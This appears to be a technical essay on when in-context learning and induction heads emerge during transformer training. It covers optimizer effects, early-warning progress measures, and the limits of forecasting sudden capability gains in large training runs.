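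They have no such proof for Adam, because it scales each weight separately, which makes the directions hard to track. But they point out that in a simplified linear network, the sign update follows exactly the same path as their simplified Muon. DeepSeek used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4, so its use is no longer limited to small experiments.

Faster learning can lead to worse generalization. A network that learns its heads one at a time may find a simple rule and reuse it, while one that learns them all at once may learn related cases separately. To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer softmax transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. With a step of 3, for example, the sequence starts 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8. The training data included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When tested on steps of −2, the transformer trained with SGD did nearly as well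 as on steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. The one trained with Adam didn't generalize to the new step either.

In another experiment, a linear network translated four items from seven input formats into seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, the network learned a shared solution that worked for all 49. With the simplified Muon, it learned the 14 combinations perfectly but failed on the other 35.

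These results may not carry over to language models. In the counting task, SGD lost its advantage when the researchers added layer normalization or feedforward networks, or used the cross-entropy loss, and language models normally use all three. Adding feedforward networks also removed the plateaus from the SGD run, so a more realistic architecture may not show the theory's successive plateaus even with SGD.

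### SGD and Adam on the same task

Zucchet and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on their task with one relevant token, using a one-layer, one-head transformer. They tuned the learning rates by hand, to 0.005 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. The fits for SGD and Adam both have an $R^2$ of at least 0.997. The table also repeats the fit for their toy model under gradient flow.

| Training | Fitted wait | Effect of doubling $S$ | Effect of doubling $D$ |
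|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient flow | $1.51\,S^{0.99}\,D^{0.49}$ | × 2.0 | × 1.4 |
| Transformer, SGD | $6.42\,S^{1.07}\,D^{1.44}$ | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |
| Transformer, Adam | $1.45\,S^{0.57}\,D^{1.31}$ | × 1.5 | × 2.5 |

Adam was up to almost 100 times faster on the hardest versions of the task. In these fits, its advantage grows roughly as the square root of the sequence length.

With SGD, the exponent for sequence length $S$ is close to the one from gradient flow, so most of the theory's error about sequence length in this task comes from the optimizer. Its error about $D$ must have another cause, because the exponent for $D$ is far too low with both optimizers.

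Treating Adam as a sign update explains why it reduces the effect of length. In the toy model, the relevant token gets half the attention once its score leads the others by $\ln(S-1)$. Doubling $S$ from 256 to 512 raises the required lead from 5.5 to 6.2, so if the lead grows at a steady rate, reaching it takes only 13% longer. Under gradient flow, the time doubles. The measured increase with Adam is 48%, which lies between the two, as expected of an optimizer that only partly removes the effect of gradient size.

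SGD also needs a learning rate small enough to stay stable where the curvature of the loss is highest. In the toy model, the curvature is about $1/(\sqrt{D}\,S)$ on the plateau, peaks during the transition, and ends at about $1/D$. With $D = 64$ and $S = 256$, even the final curvature is 32 times that of the plateau. SGD at a constant learning rate must therefore cross the plateau with much smaller steps than stability there requires.

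A similar problem can arise between different parts of a transformer at the same moment. Zucchet and colleagues cite *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Yushun Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which traces SGD's poor performance to large differences in curvature between blocks of weights. If one block has a curvature of 100 and another 0.1, the learning rate must stay below 0.02 to keep the first stable. At that rate, halving the error in the second takes about 350 updates. Adam avoids much of this slowdown by scaling each weight's step separately.

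SGD is at a large disadvantage in language models. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares Muon and SGD with momentum on a LLaMA model with 1.34 billion parameters. After a billion tokens, the validation loss was 3.22 nats with Muon and 6.22 with SGD. On an image-recognition network, the two reached almost the same accuracy. A language model with a loss of 6.22 has probably learned little beyond common tokens and short sequences, so plain SGD is not a practical way to test gradient-flow theories on text.

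Rescaling the gradient can also make learning from small weights provably fast. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) designed an optimizer that rescales the updates using the covariance of each layer's inputs. They proved that the excess error of a softmax attention network with any number of layers shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, down to a limit set by the amount of data. But their network learns one fixed linear rule, so the proof doesn't cover how long in-context learning takes to emerge.

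### When induction heads form during warmup

No published sweep seems to vary the warmup or the peak learning rate and record when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues kept the peak rate fixed and used a warmup of 1% of updates in all their own runs, so their law can't show the effect of either.

Their warmup could still have affected the exponents. Every run used a billion tokens, so warmup always ended after 10 million tokens, but the number of warmup updates depended on $B$ and $C$. The table converts their average onsets into the equivalent number of updates at the peak learning rate, assuming that the cosine decay ends at zero.

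| $B$ | $C$ | Length of warmup | Onset in updates | Equivalent updates at peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 9,800 | 20,300 | 15,400 |
| 16 | 256 | 2,400 | 6,700 | 5,500 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 310 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 19 | 810 | 700 |

With the shortest context, warmup took up almost half the training time before onset. Correcting for it changes the average context exponent between 64 and 2,048 tokens from −0.56 to −0.50, so warmup explains only a small part of why longer contexts led to earlier onsets. At the largest batch size, the main correction is for learning rate decay, because the learning rate had already fallen to about 62% of its peak when the heads formed.

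In Pythia, the onset probably fell within the warmup. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) confirms that all the models used warmup followed by cosine decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a typical warmup at 1–5% of pretraining, which for Pythia would be 1,430 to 7,150 updates. The batch-and-context law predicts an onset at about update 390. Even with a 1% warmup, the learning rate would then have been at 27% of its peak, and those 390 updates would have been equivalent to only 53 at the peak rate.

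If gradient-flow time alone set the onset, removing such a warmup would have moved the onset from update 390 to update 53, and doubling the warmup would have moved it to about 550. These figures illustrate how strongly the schedule could matter, but they aren't forecasts, because training might have become unstable without warmup. Topollai and Choromanska found that larger models and higher peak learning rates need longer warmups to train successfully.

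The eightfold range of peak learning rates across the Pythia models also counts against the idea that every model needs the same gradient-flow time to reach the onset. If they did, and all reached it during warmup, the model with 6.9 billion parameters would have needed about 2.9 times as many updates as the one with 70 million, because gradient-flow time grows with the square of the number of updates during warmup. A delay that large is hard to reconcile with the regression of Aoyama and colleagues. Wider models may avoid it because more weights contribute to each output, so a smaller step in every weight can change the output by the same amount.

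A sweep of the peak learning rate would test whether the onset follows the sum of the learning rates, but not whether Adam escapes the saddle point in the way the sign update suggests, because both gradient flow and the sign update predict that halving the rate after warmup doubles the wait. With separate keys and queries, however, halving the size of the initial weights doubles the wait under gradient flow but barely changes it under the sign update. Training small language models with Adam from several initial scales, at a constant learning rate after a very short warmup, would test whether Adam follows the sign update's prediction.

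## Can measurements inside the model give advance warning?

Even if no formula can predict before a training run starts when in-context learning will emerge, measurements taken during the run might show that it is close. The solvable models contain several hidden progress measures, which are quantities that change while the visible ability does not. For example, in the equations of Muşat and colleagues with $N = 100$, someone who could track the matching weight would have warning for more than half of the wait.

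### Hidden progress in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found such measures by working out how a one-layer transformer computed its answers. They credit the idea of such measures to 2022 work by Boaz Barak and others. Their model learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of all possible pairs and soon got those right, but it failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes over the data. Researchers call this late generalization grokking.

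The finished model adds by rotation. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and turns one number by the angle of the other. It does this at five frequencies, which set how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. Nanda and colleagues derived two measures from this:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the model's output. It falls as the rotation circuit improves.
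- Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the model on its training data. It rises as the model comes to depend on the circuit instead of on memorized answers.

| Phase | Passes over the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

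The circuit therefore formed over about 8,000 passes while test loss stayed flat. But neither measure could have given advance warning in that run, because the five frequencies come from the finished model. Nanda and colleagues also say they know of no critical level they could use to predict when the transition will happen.

### What a real forecast requires

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), Barak objects more generally that for many real tasks, we may not know which simpler components to measure, especially before any model has solved the task. A coach, by contrast, can predict an athlete's success by measuring jump height, which may grow steadily while the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. Zucchet and colleagues likewise write that researchers can typically derive such measures only after the ability has emerged.

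The objection is weaker for induction heads, because researchers already know the circuit and can apply what they learned from one model to the next. A measure would give a real forecast if it met three conditions:

1. Researchers fix the measure, and the level that counts as an alarm, before the run.
2. The alarm comes before the ability by more than the spacing between checkpoints.
3. The measure stays below the alarm level in runs where the ability never comes.

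The last condition is easy to overlook. A quantity that rises in every training run will also rise before every success.

### What changes during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for changes that many tasks share. In their main task, a model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, then gives the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. For example, if the input starts with 5, 9, 14, the output should start with 5, 14, 6. They trained a one-layer transformer with one linear attention head, using Adam and 256 new sequences per update.

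On the plateau, the model copied the first number correctly but failed on the sums. Its outputs also became repetitive. Within about 50 updates, roughly 80% of output tokens were the same as the next one. The vectors inside the model at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point the same way.

Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of the head's attention that went to the relevant positions. This share grew from near zero to about 0.8 over training. Between updates 50 and 150, it rose noticeably and repetition and similarity fell, while the loss barely moved.

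To test whether attention caused the delay, they multiplied the attention weights at the right positions by a constant. A factor of 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau and kept the similarity from rising above about 0.6, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made the plateau much longer. They also gave the model its final embeddings and attention weights and retrained the rest. This removed the plateau, but supplying the final feedforward network did not. Biasing softmax attention in a similar way let a transformer learn the bit task in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* almost at once.

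This is strong evidence that attention holds back learning on these tasks, but it doesn't provide a ready-made warning signal. Measuring attention to the right positions requires knowing which positions those are. Repetition and similarity can be measured without that knowledge, but the form they take depends on the task. When the outputs were running totals, which never repeat from one position to the next, the model reused a few tokens throughout the sequence rather than repeating neighboring ones, so a count of neighboring repeats would have missed the pattern.

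Similarity also changes too early in language models to warn of a particular ability. Gopalani and Hu had four Pythia models write eight tokens in response to each of 100 exam questions. The average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and exceeded 0.9 within a few updates. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from 0.93 at update 150 to 0.43 at update 600. A developer who saw that fall would learn that the model had left its most degenerate state, but not which abilities would follow or when.

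### Signals that arrive with the ability

The prefix-matching score easily meets the first condition, since researchers can apply the same test to any model. But it gives little advance warning, because it measures the induction head itself and so rises at about the same time as the ability to copy. In the run where Aoyama and colleagues compared four measures, only top-token accuracy clearly came later.

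Attention entropy can be measured without knowing the right attention pattern. For one query it is $-\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. Uniform attention over 16 positions has an entropy of 2.77, and equal attention to three of them has an entropy of 1.10. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tracked entropy on the bit task. In the jump the paper examines, the entropy of two heads fell sharply in the same window as the loss, between updates 2,500 and 3,000, so it gave no clear advance warning. Entropy would also fall if a head concentrated its attention on the first token of every prompt, as many trained heads do, so it could give false alarms.

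The LLC marked the start of the previous-token stage 2,000 updates before the induction stage, which looks more promising. But Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries where the LLC curve leveled off, and nobody can recognize such a point until the slope has increased again. The LLC also marked earlier stages unrelated to copying, so a change in it doesn't identify which ability is coming.

In the solvable models, some weights change before attention does, so measuring weights instead of attention could give earlier warning. In a language model, the closest counterpart to the matching weight is K-composition, which also rose well before the induction heads' attention changed. No one seems to have used it as a warning signal with a fixed threshold.

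### How training samples influence one another

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* proposes another signal, the influence between two texts. The researchers sample many sets of weights close to a checkpoint, much as they would to estimate the LLC, and record the loss on each text. The influence is the negative covariance of the two losses across these weights. If the weights that lower the loss on one repeated sequence also lower it on another, the model probably handles both with the same mechanism.

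In theory, this covariance should peak during a transition. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the sampled weights use the new solution and the rest use the old one. If the two solutions differ in loss by $\Delta_i$ on one sample and $\Delta_j$ on the other, the switch between them adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

to the covariance. With both differences at 1 nat, this is 0.01 when 1% of the weights have switched, 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. The signal should therefore be strongest halfway through the transition, which makes it better for locating a change than for announcing one.

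Public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to test this, so the study used its own retrained 14-million-parameter model, with a checkpoint every 100 updates. Each test sequence consisted of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and no two sequences shared a token. During training, the losses on repeated tokens in different sequences suddenly became much more correlated, while correlations involving the first halves stayed low. In this run, that influence signal appeared slightly after the induction score, a simpler measure, started to rise.

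Advance warning looks more possible in a second experiment. The researchers trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and, for 500 updates in each run, quadrupled the weight on tokens that completed a repeated pair. Without this change, induction heads formed at about update 7,000. Extra weight at updates 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 made them form as early as update 5,000. Extra weight at updates 2,000–2,500 had little effect on the timing, and in earlier windows it delayed the heads or kept them from forming properly.

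In the unmodified run, the correlation between losses on repeated tokens began rising faster after about update 2,000, thousands of updates before the induction heads formed. But the heads' scores rose gradually, so it's unclear which change started first. The influence measure also hasn't been tested on runs in which induction heads never form.

### A test across seeds

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested previous-token attention in the first layer against all three conditions. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings but different seeds on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before and some passages repeat. A previous-token score of at least 0.10 counted as an alarm. The ability counted as present once, in two consecutive tests, the model predicted repeated random text at least 2 nats better than text it had not seen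 before.

Across seeds, the ability emerged between updates 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 updates earlier, which is about 15% of the training time before the ability emerged. Seeds with earlier alarms also learned earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The reported times imply that Howe tested the models at least every 25 updates, so the lead is much longer than the interval between tests. A threshold on training loss, even when chosen with hindsight, predicted the order in which the seeds learned equally well but gave a median lead of only 50 updates.

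Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then used half of the 30 seeds to set a forecast window 300 updates wide and tested it on the other half. For two further tests, Howe fixed the rule before training any of the new models.

| Test | What was new | Ability emerged in the forecast window | Median lead in updates | False alarms |
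|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seeds | 15 of 15 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

The fixed window failed when the pace of learning changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and emergence 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of alarm time to emergence time varied less, ranging from 74% to 90% across 80 runs, with a median of 84%. Gradient flow would predict a steady ratio when the learning rate changes, because the change scales the length of every stage by the same factor.

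Howe therefore replaced the window with a prediction that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. For an alarm at update 5,000, that means between updates 5,550 and 6,800, most likely near 5,950. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the ability appeared within the predicted range in all five runs.

The alarm is most useful when the settings are new, because the batch-and-context law's forecast can be off by a third. If the settings are unchanged, a developer can forecast the onset from the previous run before training begins. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, the onset typically varied by only 2–16% between seeds.

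### When the early sign has another use

The previous-token alarm worked partly because previous-token heads had little use in these languages except to support copying. Howe then built a language in which the token before the current one also helps predict the next. Ten models were trained on this language without repetition, so they could not learn to copy, but the alarm still went off in all ten, between updates 650 and 4,400.

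The combined alarm goes off only if the previous-token score is high and the model already predicts repeated text slightly better. It gave no false alarms in the ten runs without repetition. In ten ordinary runs, it went off a median of 1,900 updates before the ability emerged, and the order of the alarms across seeds exactly matched the order in which the ability emerged. Howe had specified this combination before the runs, although two earlier versions of the language had failed as tests.

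Ordinary text resembles this harder language, because previous-token heads also help to predict its common three-token sequences. A developer who watched only previous-token attention in a language model should therefore expect some false alarms.

### Warnings of grokking

Alarms that don't rely on a known circuit have a weaker record, and most of the evidence concerns grokking. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities a model assigned to the right answers on 100 fixed problems. Their alarm goes off when those probabilities stop following a simple pattern over time. On new seeds, it caught four of five grokking runs, a median of 1,068 updates early, but it also went off in six of the 12 runs that didn't grok. The same rule caught no grokking runs on another set of seeds.

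Testing several seeds can show that a signal that seems to come early doesn't do so reliably. The geometric measure in *ILDR* (2026) rose before grokking in every seed, by 950 updates on average. Another measure in the same study gave its signal about 2,000 updates before grokking in three seeds, but 4,000 to 6,500 updates after it in four others.

A warning that comes very early can also be uninformative. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained on two batches in both possible orders and measured how far apart the resulting weights were. On one language task, this distance rose before grokking in all 11 runs where Xu could date both events. At slow learning rates, however, the lead was 90–97% of the time to grokking, so the distance rose almost at the start of training and did little to narrow down when grokking would happen.

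Howe's search shows why an alarm needs testing on runs that fail. One measure appeared to warn of grokking 34,200 updates ahead. In a confirmation test with rules fixed beforehand, it gave false alarms, and it had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training setup.

### The lead in models trained on text

Howe also examined public checkpoints of five Pythia models. At update 512, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, but the prefix-matching score was only 0.019 and the models could barely copy. By update 1,000, the prefix-matching score was 0.93. The induction heads therefore formed after update 512, at least 30% later than the 390 updates that the batch-and-context law predicts.

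Two generations of OLMo models show the same order, with previous-token heads forming before the model can copy. In the first, the previous-token score was high at 8 billion tokens, and copying passed Howe's threshold by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the previous-token score had passed the alarm level at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not copy at all, and the model could copy by the next checkpoint Howe reports, at 21 billion. This is better evidence that previous-token heads come first than earlier studies of large models provided, but the checkpoints are too far apart to measure how much earlier they form.

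The ratio from the artificial languages doesn't seem to hold in the Pythia models, where the alarm came between one and eight checkpoints before the ability. Wherever the gap was at least two checkpoints, the model had passed the alarm level by update 256 and learned to copy only after update 512. The ratio in those models is therefore more than 2, well above Howe's range of 1.11 to 1.36. Previous-token attention that first forms for other purposes would produce such early alarms.

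The advance warning demonstrated so far is therefore about 10–26% of the wait for one ability to emerge, in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In models trained on text, previous-token attention appears before induction heads, but no one has shown that it can predict when they will form. The combined alarm is the natural candidate for this, but it still has to be tested on models trained on text, with closely spaced checkpoints and some runs in which induction heads cannot form.

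## Could such models help anticipate sudden gains in the largest training runs?

A timing law could probably predict, to within a factor of ten, when induction heads will form in a very large training run, and a small trial run could predict it more accurately. No one has a comparable law for the abilities that developers and regulators most want to anticipate. Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the solvable models don't describe.

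### What a useful forecast would contain

The technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes safety frameworks in which AI developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities to test for, and how and when to test for them. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

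Tests like this take too long to run at every checkpoint, so it would help to know when an ability is likely to appear. A forecast would need to specify the ability, the score that counts as having it, the point in training when it should appear, and the likely error. If the predicted point is halfway through a run but could be off by a factor of two, the ability might appear anywhere from a quarter of the way through to the end. Howe's blind tests met these requirements, but only for copying in small transformers.

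### Why induction heads are the favorable case

Researchers had already worked out how the induction circuit works before they tried to determine when it forms during training, so they knew what to measure. The circuit also forms extremely early compared with the length of a current training run.

Companies seldom publish the number of training tokens, but Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Another Anthropic co-founder clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

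A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A hypothetical model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token could therefore process at most

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 2 \times 10^{11}} \approx 83 \text{ trillion tokens.}$$

Suppose this run uses $B = 2{,}048$ and $C = 8{,}192$, or about 17 million tokens per update. The batch-and-context law of Aoyama and colleagues then predicts that induction heads form after 2.1 billion tokens, or 128 updates. That is probably too early, because the run has eight times as many tokens per update as any model in their fit, and the benefit of larger batches was already shrinking among those models. If the heads needed 1,000 updates instead, they would form after 17 billion tokens, which is still only 0.02% of the run.

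The developer could narrow this range by training a small model. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size, so a model with 50 million parameters could stand in for the large one, with the same text, batch size, context length and optimizer. Training it on 17 billion tokens would take about $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a twenty-millionth of $10^{26}$, so the developer could repeat the run with many seeds.

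This works because small models also form induction heads. If an ability appears only in large models, or only after trillions of tokens, researchers can't use a cheap training run to measure how long it takes to emerge.

### From copying to other abilities

The best argument for extending the theory is that sparse attention may delay many abilities, not just copying. Zucchet and colleagues give the example of recalling facts stored in the weights, which also relies on attending to a few relevant tokens and also emerges suddenly. They cite an earlier study in which repeating the biographies of some people sped up the formation of the circuits for recalling facts, and another in which repeating a subset of examples made transformers learn certain arithmetic tasks much sooner. Repetition also speeds up learning in their theory, but these results don't show that the mechanism is the same in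 each case.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* provides more direct evidence of a common cause. In all four of its text tasks, copying attention patterns from later in training into an earlier checkpoint made the ability appear sooner.

If the wait before a sudden gain follows a power law in some property of the data, a developer could measure the exponent in small runs and use it to make predictions for a larger one. This may work better for estimating how a change in the data would alter the wait than for predicting when the gain will come. In the transformers of Zucchet and colleagues, doubling the number of relevant tokens in the context shortened the wait by about 43%, and the toy model predicts 50%. A developer planning to add more repetitive text, such as code, could use such figures to estimate which abilities will come sooner and by roughly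 how much, even without knowing when they would otherwise have come.

### How quickly extrapolations go wrong

Extrapolating a power law magnifies any error in its exponent. If the exponent is off by $\delta$ and the developer extrapolates by a factor of $F$, the predicted wait is off by a factor of $F^{\delta}$.

| Error in the exponent | Tenfold extrapolation | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
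| 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

An error of 0.14 is realistic, since Aoyama and colleagues' estimate of the batch-size exponent changed by that much when they added more models. An error of 0.5 is also possible, because the sequence-length exponent differed by that much between SGD and Adam in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. To keep the error small, the trial runs have to match the large run's optimizer, data and architecture closely.

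Architecture alone can make a large difference. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also tested MLP-Mixer, which moves information between positions with an ordinary feedforward network instead of attention. On the bit task, it outperformed the transformer by an order of magnitude at learning which positions matter. This is only one artificial task, but a formula fitted to one architecture could fail badly on another.

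Most abilities also have no known circuit to put into the equations. To apply a theory of sparse attention, researchers need to know how many tokens are relevant, how often they occur and what the model must do with them. The experimenter chooses all of these in an associative recall task, but no one can list them for a task like finding a flaw in a large program, and different models may solve that task in different ways.

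Such an ability probably has many parts, and it can't appear until all the necessary ones have formed. Suppose each part has a 90% chance of having formed by a given point, independently of the others. The chance that all of them have formed is 59% with five parts and 12% with 20. A small error in the forecast for each part therefore becomes a large error in the forecast for the whole. Parts can also depend on one another, as they do in the induction circuit, and then the times they take to form may add up.

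Forecasting the parts could still help rule out an ability, since a model without a necessary part can't have the ability. But this works only if we're sure the part is necessary. Many researchers thought few-shot learning needed a sudden growth of induction heads, until Şahin and colleagues trained a model that developed it with very few of them.

The timing of a gain varies between seeds, which adds forecast error that better exponents can't remove. A developer can train a small model 30 times to measure how much the wait before a gain varies, but is unlikely to train the largest model more than once. If the timing of an ability varies as much as it did for some prompts in the Pythia models, the best possible forecast is a probability that the ability will emerge during each stage of the run.

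### Gains from reinforcement learning

All the timing results above concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model generates its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The solvable models assume a fixed distribution of training data, but in reinforcement learning that distribution changes as the model improves, because its own answers are part of the data.

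Reinforcement learning can also produce a long wait and a sudden gain, but for another reason. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only weight, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is $p$, so following its gradient gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

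If the model starts with a success rate of one in a thousand, it takes about 1,000 units of time to reach 10% and only 27 more to reach 90%. If it starts at one in a hundred, it reaches 10% after about 95 units. The wait is long when the model rarely earns a reward. Practical algorithms often rescale rewards, which can shorten the wait, but a forecast would still need the model's success rate before reinforcement learning starts, which none of the formulas for attention include. Developers can estimate that rate by sampling many answers.

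Published figures show how much ability can change while pretraining loss stays the same. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) took the values in the table from Kaplan's charts. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
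| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Among OpenAI's models, however, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and it also outscores GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one. Even a perfect theory of pretraining would not have predicted most of these gains.

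### Forecasts that use no mechanism

A developer can also try to predict abilities from past performance, without knowing how a model produces them. Snell and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a particular task. According to Zucchet and colleagues, the performance of fine-tuned models on certain tasks can predict whether the ability will emerge in larger models. Fine-tuning helps because a fine-tuned model may show some progress while an ordinary one still performs at chance. But the method requires examples of the task, so it can't reveal an ability that no one has thought to test. It also predicts only which models will have an ability, not at which training update a model will acquire it.

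A developer could also use the threshold in pretraining loss that Du and colleagues (2024) found for exam scores in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Loss is usually easier to predict than accuracy, so the developer could forecast when the run will reach the threshold. But the threshold has to be measured on models that have already crossed it, and the table above shows how reinforcement learning can change the score at a given loss.

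Among models with similar training, loss may predict overall ability quite well. 凤凰网 also lists the values for Anthropic's recent models, including three that the company has not released. Fable 5 has a loss of 0.250 and an index score of 169.9, while Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4. A straight line through these two gives the following predictions for the unreleased models:

| Internal model | Loss | Predicted index | Actual index |
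|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 178.7 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 183.8 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188.2 | 186.3 |

The errors are two to three points, about half the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. This check was done in hindsight on a handful of closely related models, and it uses Fable 5.2 to help predict two older models. The same approach would have predicted no improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which differ by 10.5 points.

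Predicting the index is also not the same as predicting a particular ability. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In a standard version, a model with ability $c$ has an expected score on a benchmark of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(c-d)}},$$

where $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $k$ sets how steeply scores rise. With $d = 180$ and $k = 0.2$, the expected score is 12% at $c = 170$, 50% at 180 and 88% at 190. A steady rise in the index can therefore predict a rapid rise on one benchmark. But if every model so far scores zero, the results show only that $d$ is high. The index can forecast how an ability will develop once it has started to appear, which is too late for the warning a developer would want most.

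Training compute is an even weaker predictor. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, so the same number of operations now produces a much more capable model. Outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, some of which advanced the frontier with less than $10^{26}$ operations. Compute still matters a great deal for research as a whole, because companies also use it for experiments and for generating data, but the total for a single training run is a poor guide to the resulting model. Timing formulas have a similar weakness, since a better training recipe can change the number of tokens needed before an ability emerges.

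Other forecasts extend trends over time. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, then uses that rating to predict its scores on software, cybersecurity and research benchmarks. It makes separate forecasts for models with basic tools and prompts and for models with carefully optimized ones, because this difference can change scores a lot.

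This kind of forecast depends on the trend continuing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend from that date would have predicted only a little over half of the later rise. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

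### What laboratories track now

OpenAI and Anthropic both follow pretraining loss closely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements and argued that developers should use loss as a shared way to compare models. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but wants to combine it with measurements of the finished model, including a capability index, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

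Loss hasn't fallen at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. Over the next nine months, the first line would have predicted a fall of 0.017, and the second gives 0.117. According to 凤凰网, METR also found that the capability index had not accelerated nearly as much as loss, so the relationship between the two had changed. The data may exaggerate the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

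A company would also have to convert a threshold found at another company before using it. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.75, and another divides it into 1,300 with an average loss of 0.58, both predict the passage about equally well.

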